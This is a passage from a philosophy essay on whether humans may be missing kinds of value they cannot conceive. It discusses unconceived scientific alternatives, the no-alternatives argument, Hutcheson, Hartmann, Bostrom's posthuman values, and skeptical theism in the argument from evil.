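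McBrayer interprets "if he were going to win" in a standard way for statements about what would have happened. We consider the possible situation where Holt wins that is otherwise most like the actual one, and ask what his evidence would be there. Wykstra and Perrine think CORNEA is about probability instead. On their reading, we consider *all* the ways Holt might have a winning ticket, weight them by how likely they are, and ask how likely his evidence would be.

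To test this, Wykstra and Perrine need a case in which Holt starts out undecided and the evidence changes his mind. McBrayer had suggested that Holt doesn't know the size of the lottery until someone tells him. But they calculate that if every size from one ticket to a million is equally likely, Holt's chance of winning is about 1 in 70,000 even before he is told, so he should already expect to lose.

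They therefore change the story. Holt buys the only ticket in a Dutch church raffle, which is certain to win, and one ticket in a Catholic raffle with a million tickets. His brother steals one of them, and Holt doesn't know which he has left. The brother, who always confesses truthfully, then admits taking the Dutch ticket. Holt now rightly believes that he has a losing ticket.

On McBrayer's interpretation, this evidence fails CORNEA. If Holt's remaining ticket were going to win, it would be through sheer luck in the Catholic raffle, and his brother would have made the same confession. On the probability interpretation it passes easily. Before the confession, nearly all the chance that Holt had a winner came from the possibility that he still had the Dutch ticket, in which case his brother would have confessed to taking the other one. If Holt has a winner, the probability of the confession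 he heard is therefore only about one in a million. (Wykstra and Perrine arrive at one in two million, because they forget to adjust the weights for the assumption that Holt has a winner. Boyce sets the calculation up correctly.)

These interpretations have very different consequences for kinds that nobody has conceived. If we consider the possible situations in which there is a further kind of value, the one most like ours is presumably one where that kind is so well hidden that we think exactly what we think now. On McBrayer's interpretation, failing to conceive of a further kind would then never satisfy CORNEA. On the probability interpretation, we must also consider the kinds we would have noticed.

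Suppose again that the probability of a further kind is 0.3. If there is one, let the chance be 80 per cent that it is noticeable, so that people would have conceived of it with a probability of 0.9, and 20 per cent that it is completely hidden. Then

$$c = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.72,$$

and the failure to conceive of a further kind lowers its probability from 30 to about 11 per cent. Hidden kinds now account for most of what remains.

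If someone only ever claimed that a *hidden* kind exists, our failure to conceive of it doesn't count against the claim, but the claim starts with a probability of only 6 per cent in this example. Perrine and Wykstra accept a similar point about religion in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*. A believer can add details to the claim that God exists so that it fits the evidence better, but the detailed claim can't be more probable than the simple claim it includes.

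### Darwin and the theory he did not think of

To estimate how likely people are to think of something that exists, we need cases where we know the thing existed and can check whether people thought of it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford presented such cases from the history of science in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006).

Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, as Spallanzani did when he tested the bats' known senses one after another. This works only if the true theory is among those they consider. Konstantinou (2022) notes in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* that the French physicist Pierre Duhem asked whether anyone would dare claim that no other hypothesis was imaginable. Stanford later argued that history gives us reason to think there usually were other imaginable hypotheses, which scientists had missed.

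One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which Stanford also discusses in the article *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. To explain why children resemble their parents, Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the child. Under this theory, which he named *pangenesis*, a child has its mother's nose because particles from her nose produced it.

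But two things can also resemble each other because they have a common cause, as two photographs do when they are printed from the same negative. Pangenesis is like photographing a print to make another, while the explanation biologists now accept is more like printing both from one negative. The egg from which the mother grew contained hereditary material that shaped her nose, and she passed copies of some of it on to her child, without her nose contributing anything. Stanford argues that Darwin didn't conceive of a common-cause explanation, although the evidence of the time supported it well.

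Darwin's cousin Francis Galton did develop such an explanation in the 1870s. He supposed that a fertilised egg contains many hereditary elements, and that a few develop into the cells of the body while the rest remain dormant and can pass to the next generation.

Stanford concludes from many such cases that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes this as an induction from the whole history of science, across all fields and periods, to its present and future. The older *pessimistic induction* starts from the fact that many successful theories turned out to be false. Stanford instead claims, as Votsis explains in a review of the book, that theorists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the available evidence supported about equally well. If so, $c$ has often been low even for clever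 people who worked hard on a problem.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, argues that Stanford adds less to the older argument than he seems to. Scientific realists, who believe that our best theories are at least roughly true, could already answer that argument by trusting the parts of a theory that are likely to survive when scientists replace it. For example, Galton, in *A Theory of Heredity*, kept Darwin's idea that the body consists of many partly independent units and rejected only his account of how they pass to the next generation.

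*Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus 2009) defends Stanford's induction against Chakravartty's charge that it is a red herring. Science has a mixed record, and Magnus thinks unconceived alternatives help explain its failures. The older pessimistic induction shows only that theories often fail.

*Presume It Not* argues, against Stanford, that biologists have long known that it is risky to accept a theory merely because it is the best explanation anyone has thought of, and that they therefore look for independent evidence that the supposed cause exists and make modest claims when they can't find any. Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis". If this is right, the example shows that Darwin missed an alternative, but not that biologists were too confident in pangenesis.

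Another reply is that far more scientists are working now than in Darwin's time, with better instruments and mathematics, so they should be more likely to find alternative theories. Stanford's defenders can answer that today's scientists still have human minds and still rely on eliminating the rival theories they know about.

Chakravartty's reply would be little help to someone who thinks their list of values is complete. Biologists had to give up pangenesis when they accepted a rival explanation, but an ethicist who discovers a new kind of value can keep the old ones and still hold, for example, that friendship is good in itself. So even if every value on the list survives, the list may be incomplete, and incompleteness is the only mistake in question.

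Stanford's cases are limited evidence about such lists for two reasons. First, they come from science, where people can test a new idea by experiment, and we can't assume that $c$ is the same for kinds of value. Second, somebody eventually found all of them, as biologists found the animal senses, so they support the claim that there are things nobody has conceived *yet* but are very weak evidence about things we cannot conceive.

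### The no-alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes reason in the opposite direction from Stanford. They have tried hard to find an alternative to a theory and failed, so they become more confident in the theory. Some physicists defend string theory in this way, because experiments that could test it directly are far out of reach. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under certain assumptions this is good reasoning. Their proof uses four variables:

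- $T$ is the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations.
- $F$ is the fact that scientists have not found an alternative that satisfies the same theoretical constraints, fits the same data and makes distinguishable predictions.
- $Y$ is the number of such alternatives that there are, whether or not anyone has found them.
- $D$ is how difficult the problem is for the scientists who are working on it.

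They make five assumptions about these variables:

1. If we already knew how many alternatives there were, learning that nobody had found one would not change how probable $T$ is.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes scientists less likely to find one, and a harder problem never makes them more likely to.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is right.
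5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes it more likely both that the theory is right and that scientists find no alternative.

It follows that

$$P(T \mid F) > P(T),$$

so the failure to find an alternative makes the theory more probable. The failure suggests that there are few alternatives, and if there are few, scientists are less likely to have picked the wrong theory. This holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we are not certain that there are.

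Suppose a theory has either no alternatives or ten, with equal probability. The theory has a 0.9 probability of being right if there are none and 0.3 if there are ten, so its overall probability is initially 0.6. If there are ten, scientists have a 0.8 probability of finding at least one. If they find none, the probability that none exist rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, and the probability that the theory is right rises to 0.8.

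But scientists may also have failed because the problem was too hard. If the example includes an even chance that the problem is so hard they would have found nothing in any case, their failure raises the probability of the theory from 0.6 to only 0.675, an increase of 12.5%. It raises the probability that the problem is too hard from 0.5 to 0.625, an increase of 25%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their theorem shows that the failure supports the theory, but it does not show that the support is strong.

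One suggestion is to use a field's track record to decide how much a failure to conceive of alternatives counts as evidence that none exist. If similar theories have repeatedly made correct predictions, scientists in that field seem to be good at finding the right theory, which would be surprising if each problem had many other solutions. Particle physicists had long believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data. They were confident that experiments would find some version of it, although they did not know which, and in 2012 experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, found a Higgs particle.

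Some philosophers doubt that the argument establishes much. Tushar Menon objects that it makes a significant difference only if we choose implausible initial probabilities for the number of alternatives. In reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* argues that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful field of research. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that the proof can't convince an empiricist who doubts that anything except observation of its subject matter can support a theory, because only someone who already accepts other kinds of support would grant the proof's assumptions.

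### Why the argument works badly for inconceivable kinds

An ethicist might try to use the no-alternatives argument to show that his list of values is complete. Let $Y$ be the number of kinds of value missing from the list, and $T$ the claim that none is missing. The argument and the rule for failed attempts then both imply that his failure to find another kind supports $T$, provided that he was more likely to fail if the list was complete than if it wasn't.

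If we cannot conceive of the missing kinds, this proviso is false, because we will fail to think of them whether there are none, three or a thousand. The fifth assumption requires the number of missing kinds to affect whether we find one, so it doesn't hold, and our failure doesn't change the probability that such kinds exist. That probability may still be low, just as a needle straight from a sealed packet is probably free of viruses even though the doctor can't check by looking at it.

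An ethicist who allows that there may be missing kinds of value that humans can conceive, as well as kinds they can't, can satisfy the fifth assumption, because he might have found the conceivable ones. If he finds none, the list is more likely to be complete, but mainly because he is less likely to have missed something a human could think of.

The assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives is also doubtful here. If reality contains many kinds of value very unlike the ones we know, that may be partly why the subject is too hard for us. We would then be more likely to find none when many are missing. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg 2014) identifies this as an assumption of the original proof and proves a more general theorem. Even with that theorem, our failure is not evidence against missing kinds if we were just as likely to fail when there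 were many as when there were none.

It is also unclear how to count kinds of value. Dawid and colleagues treat two theories as different only if they make different predictions, and leave the details to scientists in the field. Kinds of value don't predict the results of experiments, and ethicists disagree about whether, for example, the enjoyment of music and the enjoyment of food are one kind or two.

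Physicists could point to earlier theories that had passed experimental tests. Dawid and colleagues conclude that their argument could in principle support a philosophical theory too, but they add that philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests from which to measure how strong the support is. The ethicist therefore can't use such a record to tell whether he has failed to find further kinds of value because there are none or because they are too hard for him to conceive.

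## From missing senses to missing kinds of value

Even if there are colours no human can see, there might be no kinds of value that humans miss. An ethicist could accept everything biologists have discovered about bats and fish and still deny that anyone needs a sense to find out what is good. To extend the argument to value, a philosopher has to explain what we could be missing and why we wouldn't notice.

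### Hutcheson's moral sense

Francis Hutcheson, who later taught moral philosophy at Glasgow, held that we do need a sense to find out what is morally good. He set out this theory in two books, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson (1694—1745)* dates to 1725 and 1728. In the first, *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, Hutcheson agrees with Locke that a definition cannot give a simple idea to someone who lacks the sense that supplies it. He adds that we can desire a thing only for qualities we have senses to perceive. A blind man who desires something beautiful must desire it for its regular shape, its softness or the sweetness of a voice, since he has no idea of its colour.

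In the second book, Hutcheson defines a sense as any tendency of the mind to receive ideas, and to feel pleasure or pain, independently of the will. By this definition, a sense doesn't need its own organ. Besides the external senses, he counts a sense of beauty and harmony, a "publick sense" that makes us glad when others are happy, a moral sense by which we perceive virtue and vice, and a sense of honour. He thinks there may be others, such as a sense of dignity. He also holds that moral perceptions are involuntary. As long as we believe that someone acted out of kindness, we can't help approving, just as we can't make wormwood taste sweet.

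A creature without the moral sense would therefore have no idea of moral goodness. It could notice that generous neighbours are useful, and could act generously for a reward. It might even use the word "virtuous" correctly for years, like the child who praised the smell of dinner without being able to smell it.

Hutcheson also links senses to kinds of value. He says we call things good or evil because they cause pleasant or unpleasant perceptions in some creature that can feel, so to understand the kinds of good and evil we must know what senses we have. He was interested in human senses, but his reasoning applies to any creature that feels pleasure, so a creature with an additional sense would have an additional kind of good.

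His examples of people who miss a value are more useful here than blindness. Some people hear perfectly well and can tell a higher note from a lower one, but get no pleasure from music. A botanist may know the leaf, root and seed of every plant in a valley and feel none of a poet's delight in the view. These people detect everything the others detect, so if they miss a value, better eyes or ears would not help.

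A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, can accept all this and still deny that a new sense would bring a new kind of value. She would say that Hutcheson's senses all supply the same good, pleasure. Whether she is right depends on whether we sort goods by the sense that supplies them or by what makes them good. But new perceptions don't always bring new kinds of value. The five people who saw olo may have enjoyed it and satisfied their curiosity, but pleasure and knowledge were already familiar kinds of value.

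Hutcheson is also too confident about how to list the senses. He thinks this takes little argument, because we can become certain by paying close attention to our own minds. The blind walkers who thought they felt walls on their faces were doing this too, but they were wrong about which sense they were using.

### Hartmann's small circle

Hutcheson thought that nothing would be good if no creature could enjoy it. The early twentieth-century German philosophers Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann were value realists. They thought that values exist independently of people and that people can fail to notice them, which they called *value-blindness*. Scheler held that we become aware of values through feeling, and that reason is as blind to them as the ear is to colours.

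According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann*, Hartmann compared values with mathematical objects. Both are timeless. There are geometrical shapes that no physical thing has ever had, and there may likewise be values that nobody has ever realised. Nobody knows the full range of either. Hartmann thought that people are aware of only a small circle of values at any time, and that this circle shifts as their culture changes and as they grow up.

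Hartmann's *Ethics* (1926) supports this with a survey of Western morality. The Greeks prized courage, wisdom and self-control, and Christians added brotherly love. His modern values include what Nietzsche called "love of the remotest", a concern for what humanity ought to become. Some were so new that he had trouble naming them. If he is right, intelligent people in earlier centuries thought hard about how to live and still missed some values entirely, as Darwin missed the common-cause explanation of heredity.

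But the history of morality is harder to interpret than the history of heredity. Children inherited their features in the same way before anyone understood how. When a new ideal spreads, people may have discovered a value that was always there, or they may have begun to care about something new, as they once began to care about winning at chess. The historical record would look much the same in either case. Some of the new values may be old ones applied more widely. Love of the remotest, for example, could be ordinary benevolence towards people who don't exist yet.

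Hartmann's theory also gives less support to *inconceivable* kinds of value than it seems to. In his view, humans are able to feel every value, but each culture draws attention to only some of them. The values we are missing would then be merely unconceived, and people in another century could come to appreciate them. His examples are all values that people once missed and now see.

One of his ideas does suggest which values people are likely to miss. He distinguishes a value's *strength*, which shows in how serious it is to violate it, from its *height*, which shows in how much merit there is in fulfilling it. He thinks the highest values are the weakest. For example, murder is a grave wrong but refraining from it earns no praise, while great generosity is admirable but few people complain when it is absent. If he is right, the values we have missed are probably high ones, because people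 would have protested violations of strong ones.

### Bostrom's chimpanzees

A more recent version of the argument comes from transhumanism, a movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) calls beings with vastly greater capacities than ours *posthuman*. He points out that chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of our relationships, and we may be equally unable to understand what posthumans would care about. The ways of living open to us are presumably a tiny part of what is possible, and he thinks it is not far-fetched to suppose that some of the others are extremely valuable.

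Bostrom says that we lack the brainpower to understand posthuman life, much as we lack the brainpower to picture a sphere in 200 dimensions or to read and remember every book in the Library of Congress. He does not claim that posthuman thoughts would be beyond human language. A mathematician can describe the sphere exactly, so his argument is mostly about what we cannot imagine, and only partly about what we cannot conceive.

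The chimpanzee is a better example than the blind man in one way, because what it lacks is clearly valuable. But it has the same weakness, since we can tell that the chimpanzee is missing something only because we are not chimpanzees.

It is also unclear whether the chimpanzee misses out on any *kind* of value. Chimpanzees have companions, solve problems and enjoy their food. Human friendship and science may be richer versions of the same goods.

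Bostrom's argument is more persuasive if we start with a simpler animal. An oyster, if it feels anything, may feel comfort and discomfort, but it has no friends and understands nothing. If friendship and understanding are good in themselves, apart from the pleasure they give, then new kinds of good became possible as animals evolved new mental capacities. It would be surprising if humans had evolved the last capacity that could bring a new kind of good. This gives some positive reason to expect further kinds, which the story of the blind man does not. But it generalizes from only two or three steps, and it won't persuade a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

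Bostrom draws too strong a conclusion from his example of longer lives. If Beethoven and Goethe were still alive and healthy, he writes, they might have become rigid old grumps, or they might have reached levels of maturity we can barely imagine. Because we cannot rule out the second possibility, he concludes that there is "at least a serious possibility" of something very precious outside human life, and that this is a reason to go and find out. But we cannot rule out the first possibility either, so being unable to rule out the second doesn't show that it is likely enough to act on.

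### What could detect a value

Biologists established that bats echolocate by building an instrument that detected the sound and watching what the bats did when they couldn't hear. We can ask how far values resemble sensible qualities by asking whether value could have counterparts to the sound, the instrument, and the bats' behavior.

Hutcheson's moral sense works on ideas that other faculties have already supplied. An act of kindness reaches the people who admire it only through the light and sound by which they see and hear it. Unlike sight, which has light and the eye, the moral sense has no physical stimulus or organ of its own, so it would have no place on Macpherson's map of the senses. For the same reason, giving someone a new organ, such as one for magnetic fields, would not be enough to reveal a new kind of value to them.

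Instruments do not help much either. A brain scanner might one day measure how much pleasure someone feels, and therefore how much value her experience has if pleasure is good, but it couldn't show that pleasure *is* good. Pierce's detector could reveal bats' sounds before anyone knew what the sounds were for, because everyone agreed on what counted as a sound. To build a detector for an unknown kind of value, we would first have to know which physical differences to look for and why they mattered.

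Behaviour is the most promising of the three. A colour-blind man can find out whether his friends see something he misses by asking each of them, separately, to sort socks that all look the same to him. If they make the same piles, they are responding to a real difference. He could similarly test people who claim to perceive a value that he doesn't, by showing each of them, separately, a hundred lives or works of art and asking which ones have it.

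If they agreed, he would know that they weren't making it up, but not that what they had noticed was good. Two wine critics who trained at the same school may agree perfectly about which wines have "nobility" only because of their training. An animal's behaviour has the same limitation. A moth that repeatedly flies to a lamp is evidently attracted to it, but we don't conclude that the lamp is good for the moth. By contrast, a blinded bat that flies between twigs without touching them must be getting information about the twigs.

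Svoboda (2011), in *Why there is no evidence for the intrinsic value of non-humans*, argues that no observation could give us evidence that things such as forests have value in themselves, independently of any mind. We can conceive of two worlds with exactly the same trees, birds and streams, where the forest has this value in one but not in the other. Everything we could observe would be the same in both, so our observations don't justify us in thinking that we live in the world where the forest has value. He assumes that humans have no special faculty for perceiving value directly.

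Svoboda's argument needs more than our being able to conceive of this second world. We can also conceive of a world where everything looks as if there were electrons but there are none, and physicists are still entitled to believe in electrons, because electrons explain what they observe. So Svoboda must also claim that a forest's value explains nothing we observe. That is plausible, since the birds would nest in the trees whether or not the forest was good in itself.

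Many realists would object that the second world is impossible. They hold that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way, so if one forest is valuable, an exact duplicate must be too. The worthless duplicate may be like a largest prime number, which we can describe although it cannot exist. But even if these realists are right, they still have to find out *which* other properties make a thing valuable, and they can't do that by observation alone.

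Someone who believes in unknown kinds of value may prefer to reject the assumption that we have no special faculty for perceiving value. Hutcheson and Scheler thought that we do have one, at least for some values. If they are right, there may be other values that it does not detect. If Svoboda is right, the world would look the same whether or not unknown values existed, so nothing we could observe would count for or against them.

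### Judges who have known both

Montaigne's blind gentleman learned that he lacked sight from people who could see. John Stuart Mill proposed relying on people with similarly wider experience to compare pleasures. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that if all or almost all those who have experienced two pleasures prefer one of them, apart from any feeling that they ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. He added that a pig might disagree with Socrates about which life is better, but only because the pig knows no life except its own.

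Asking experienced judges works reasonably well for goods that some humans know and others don't. Someone who was bored by chamber music for years and then came to love it can tell us whether it was worth the trouble. But no one can judge a kind of good that no human has experienced. When we compare human and posthuman life, we are like Mill's pig, which knows only its own side of the comparison.

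A person who became posthuman could compare the two lives only if she remembered being human, and she might not. Bostrom compares becoming posthuman with an infant's growing up, and adults remember almost nothing of infancy, so they are poor judges of whether it was better. Even with a perfect memory, she might be an unreliable judge. Suppose a drug made people love counting floor tiles and find all their earlier pleasures dull. Everyone who had tried both lives would prefer counting tiles, so by Mill's test that would be the better life.

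Bostrom accepts part of this in *Human vs. Posthuman* (Hughes, Bostrum and Moreno, 2007), a set of letters in which he answers the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Agar had pointed out that we don't adopt a dog's values because its nose is better than ours, and had asked why we should adopt a posthuman's. Bostrom replies that even if values are objective, we needn't defer to a posthuman merely because it is clever and has sharp senses. It might be morally corrupt or lack whatever sensitivity is needed to recognise value. If values are subjective, we have even less reason to defer, since its values might not be ours.

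Mill's judges also have to experience whatever they compare. If there were a kind of value unconnected with anyone's experience, nobody could qualify to judge it.

### Values we would want on full acquaintance

Bostrom thinks that unknown values could already be ours, so he does not need posthuman judges. He borrows a theory from the American philosopher David Lewis, which holds that your values are exactly the things you would *want to want* if you were fully acquainted with them and thought about them as clearly as you could. Wanting something is not enough. An addict may want heroin but wish he didn't, and in that case heroin is not one of his values.

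Theories like this are called *dispositional*, because they make value depend on how we are disposed to respond under certain conditions. If they are correct, we can be wrong about our own values. Agar's example is a music lover who has never heard Bach's Mass in B minor. The Mass may already be among his musical values, because he would enjoy it if he knew it. Bostrom thinks some features of posthuman life may likewise be values for us, even though we lack the faculties to become acquainted with them and so don't want them now.

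Agar replies in the 2007 letters that this misreads Lewis, who was trying to explain the values we have, not those we might acquire after a lobotomy or decades of heroin. Lewis warns that when we imagine something to find out whether we value it, imagining it must not change what we value. For example, a drunk woman says she wants to drive home, but if she fully imagined the drive, she would recognise the danger and stop wanting to. It makes no difference that some perfect being could drive safely when drunk, because the question is about her, with her limitations. Agar thinks that a posthuman's taste in symphonies is just as irrelevant to our musical values.

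Agar is right that some changes create new values instead of revealing old ones, but gaining a capacity is not always like a lobotomy. If a man born blind gains his sight and loves watching the sea, we would naturally say that he had been missing something he would have valued. His tastes may have stayed the same while he discovered something new that suited them.

The harder case is a sense that no human has ever had. Suppose engineers offer to give Maria a sense of magnetic north, which they can wire so that facing north feels either delightful or nauseating. Until they choose, nothing about Maria determines how she would respond, so Lewis's theory doesn't determine whether the feeling is a value for her. Bostrom might say that she would welcome the new sense out of curiosity, whatever it felt like. If so, she would be valuing knowledge, which people already recognize as a value.

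A dispositional theory easily allows for kinds of value that humans cannot conceive, as long as they are values for someone else. If a dolphin would want to want some experience that depends on its sonar, that experience is a value for the dolphin, even if we cannot imagine it. But the theory makes it doubtful that something we cannot conceive could be a value *for us*.

### When value depends on the valuer

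In a later essay on becoming posthuman, Bostrom says his position is consistent with many theories of value. That may be true of his claim that longer and healthier lives would be good, but the claim that there are kinds of value humans cannot conceive of depends much more on which theory is right.

The comparison with colour works best if realism is true, but realists also have the most trouble explaining how anyone could discover a value that humans miss. The less a value's existence depends on us, the less reason we have to expect that we have noticed it or ever will.

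Other philosophers think that we *project* value onto things. Hume said that taste gilds and stains objects with colours borrowed from our own feelings. Hutcheson similarly saw no reason to call objects beautiful if there were no mind with a sense of beauty to contemplate them, and he suggested that animals may delight in things that look ugly to us because their senses are different. If all value is like this, a creature with feelings that we lack would project a kind of value that we don't. If we denied that any creature could respond to the world in this way, we would be wrong about how creatures can respond, but we would have missed no fact about the world itself. Locke's blind man, by contrast, is wrong about tomatoes as well as about other people's experiences when he denies that there are colours.

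Constructivists hold that values are whatever a suitable process of reasoning would lead people to accept, roughly as the best opening in chess follows from the rules. They can allow for values that nobody has thought of yet, because nobody has finished the reasoning. But if humans could carry out the process, we could conceive of its results. Creatures who reasoned from other starting points might arrive at values we could never reach, and these would be values for them.

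The argument from missing senses can survive on each of these theories, but its conclusion depends on the theory. If realism is true, there may be goods that we fail to see. On the other theories, there may be creatures who care about things we could never care about, and we would need a further argument to show that we have any reason to mind.

### Can an unknown good be a reason?

Some critics think that goods we cannot understand should have no influence on what we do. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that an unknown cannot be a reason, let alone a good one. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still have reasons to try it, because it is safe, it looks fun, and he enjoys flying. Nobody could give such reasons for a kind of value that nobody understands. Vaccari also objects to Bostrom's picture of human life as a small region inside a larger space of possible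 lives. The picture suggests that reaching more of the space is always better, but it gives no reason to prefer one point outside the human region to another, such as giving our children gills rather than wings or a love of the smell of dog excrement.

In *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, Rubin (2008) compares belief in posthuman goods with religious faith. Transhumanists begin by promising health, happiness and long life, which everyone understands. But these words get their meaning from human life, and in a life different enough from ours they might mean something else. For example, we admire the wish to become a better person partly because becoming better is hard, and it might not be hard for someone who could buy an upgrade. Rubin thinks that believers in an unknowable heaven are better off than transhumanists, because their religion gives them guidance they can understand on how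 to live until they get there.

One reply Bostrom could make is that his case rests mainly on values we already have. In the 2007 letters he points out that most of us want to avoid cancer, and that we don't stop wanting this at seventy. He says that if people no longer died of disease, but other causes of death stayed the same, they would live for about a thousand years on average. This answers Rubin's charge that he relies on faith, but it means giving up the argument from missing senses, since health is not an unknown kind of value.

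He also replies that people could explore gradually and judge each step before taking the next. Rubin answers that Bostrom himself wants to reach "hitherto inaccessible realms of value", and that after enough steps people might be judging by standards we wouldn't recognise. The drug that makes people love counting tiles could also work gradually. Small steps make it easier to turn back and let people who have taken a step discuss it with people who haven't, but they don't guarantee that the people at the end are right.

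Vaccari's principle is too strong in any case. A geologist can have good reason to drill without knowing what she will find, but she needs evidence that similar places often contain something worth having. We have hardly any such evidence for unknown kinds of value, beyond the short series that runs from the oyster to us. Rubin's charge is fair against anyone who is confident that such goods exist, but thinking that they might exist doesn't require faith.

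### Unknown bads

Hutcheson's principle covers evil as well as good, because a sense that can please can also hurt. The few people born unable to feel pain may not know what is so bad about it, however often they see others scream. Similarly, there may be ways of suffering that no human can imagine. If Bostrom is right that human lives are a tiny part of what is possible, the rest may include not only extremely good lives but also lives that are extremely bad in ways we have no word for.

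We might even be subject to an unknown kind of bad already. Someone who has slept poorly since childhood may think everyone feels as he does, and discover how bad he felt only when a doctor treats him. Tiredness is a familiar kind of bad, but his case shows that a person can live with something bad for decades and have nothing to compare it with. Pain is hard to overlook because it evolved to get our attention, but an unknown kind of bad might have no such function.

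Vaccari turns his objection against people who want to forbid human enhancement because they fear a dreadful posthuman future. He argues that if an unknown good is no reason to pursue enhancement, an unknown bad is no reason to stop it. If unknown values do give us reasons, we have to consider the bad ones as well as the good. If Maria treats the possibility that the new sense will reveal a good beyond human conception as a reason to accept the engineers' offer, she must also treat the possibility that it will expose her to an equally inconceivable misery as a reason to refuse. Unless she has evidence that one is more likely or would matter more, she will have to decide based on things she understands, such as whether the operation is safe and whether she could have the sense switched off.

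## Unknown goods in the argument from evil

Maria had to decide whether a good she could not conceive gave her a reason to act. Philosophers of religion have argued for more than forty years about whether such goods could give God a reason to allow suffering. Some believers say that God may allow terrible suffering for the sake of a good that no human has thought of. Their opponents answer that if no good we know of would justify him, probably no good would. This dispute contains the most detailed examination of that inference.

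### The fawn and the child

William Rowe first published his argument in 1979. He restates it in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* (2006). Lightning starts a forest fire that terribly burns a fawn, which lies in agony for five days before it dies. A being who could do anything and knew everything could easily have put out the fire or let the fawn die at once. Rowe calls an evil *pointless* if God could have prevented it without losing a greater good or having to allow something at least as bad. He argues as follows:

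1. Probably, some evils are pointless (the fawn's suffering, for example).
2. If God exists, no evil is pointless.
3. So, probably, God does not exist.

Most theists accept the second premise, so the dispute is about the first. Rowe chose a fawn because fawns don't have free will, so nobody can blame its suffering on its own bad choices. Even the greatest good he can think of, eternal life in God's loving presence, doesn't seem to require a fawn to burn, or to suffer for five days instead of four. Later writers added the case of a five-year-old girl whom an attacker raped, beat and strangled.

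### Infants and parents

*Skeptical theism* is the view that humans know too little about God's possible reasons to conclude that such evils are pointless. Stephen Wykstra, who proposed CORNEA in reply to Rowe, defended it by comparing us to infants. A baby who feels a needle does not know what a blood test is for, and our understanding may fall as far short of God's as the baby's does of its parents'. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* adds that the more intelligent and capable parents are, the more they plan for goods in their child's distant future. God's reasons may therefore concern a future that we cannot see. Wykstra concludes that if God exists, we should expect to find a lot of suffering inexplicable.

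Rowe replies that God could know goods beyond our understanding without allowing suffering for their sake, just as a doctor who knows many drugs her patient has never heard of may still prescribe aspirin. He adds that we would probably recognise these goods once they came about, because they would involve the creatures who had suffered. To explain why we haven't, Wykstra has to suppose that they lie in the distant future or in another life. Rowe says this further religious belief doesn't follow from the claim that God exists.

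He also thinks the comparison with parents counts against God. When a small child is in hospital and can't understand why, loving parents sit by the bed and comfort him rather than go on holiday and leave everything to the nurses. But many people have suffered horribly without any sense that God was with them.

A skeptical theist can answer that God's silence may also serve some good we don't know of, and Rowe admits that this is possible. But anyone who gives this answer relies on parents knowing more than their children and ignores that parents also comfort them. The comparison with parents then illustrates how a good could be hidden from us, but gives little reason to think that God has hidden one.

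### Representative goods

Other skeptical theists argue from human limitations and don't need the comparison with parents. William Alston listed six such limitations, which Almeida and Oppy summarise in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*. We lack data, we face more complexity than we can handle, and we have trouble working out what is possible. We also don't know the full range of possibilities or values, and our ability to make careful value judgments is limited.

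Only ignorance of the full range of values directly concerns unknown kinds of good. The other limitations could keep us from seeing God's reason even if we knew every kind of good, because we might not see how a familiar good depended on the fawn's suffering. A beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win but often can't see how a particular move will help.

Michael Bergmann states the view more exactly, in three theses that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He says we have no good reason to think that what we know gives us a representative sample of

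- the goods that are possible;
- the evils that are possible;
- the ways in which a possible good can depend on someone's permitting a possible evil.

These theses do not imply that the goods we know are *un*representative. In *Epistemic Humility, Arguments from Evil, and Moral Skepticism*, Howard-Snyder (2009) says he has no idea whether they are representative, just as he has no idea whether the number of Douglas firs in a certain park is odd.

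A sample is representative of a population with respect to some feature if about the same proportion of each has it. Howard-Snyder points out that Microsoft's employees are representative of humanity in their planet of origin but not in their income. A gardener can reasonably conclude that no hot pepper flowers in early spring if she has grown many varieties and none did, but not if she has grown only habaneros. In the argument from evil, the relevant feature is whether a good would justify God in permitting the evils in question.

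Rowe came to rely on a similar step, arguing that since no good we know of would justify God in permitting these evils, probably no good would. He later admitted that this step seems to require the known goods to be representative of all goods, and that the objection had reduced his confidence in it.

Howard-Snyder also argues that we should be in doubt about whether the goods we know are a random sample. In a random sample, every member of the population has an equal chance of being chosen. But we could not have known a good we lacked the concepts to understand, so our sample can be random only if we have the concepts to understand every good. He thinks it would be extraordinarily lucky if evolution had given us all those concepts, just as it would be if evolution had equipped us to understand every possible theory of physics.

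This is a good reason to be unsure that our sample is random, but a sample can be representative without being random. Microsoft's employees are not a random sample of humanity, for example, but they are representative in the planet they come from. The goods we know of would be a misleading sample only if goods that are hard for humans to understand were also more likely to justify terrible suffering. They might be, since a good great enough to outweigh a child's murder might be very unlike anything in our lives. But this is speculation, and Howard-Snyder's argument doesn't show that it is true.

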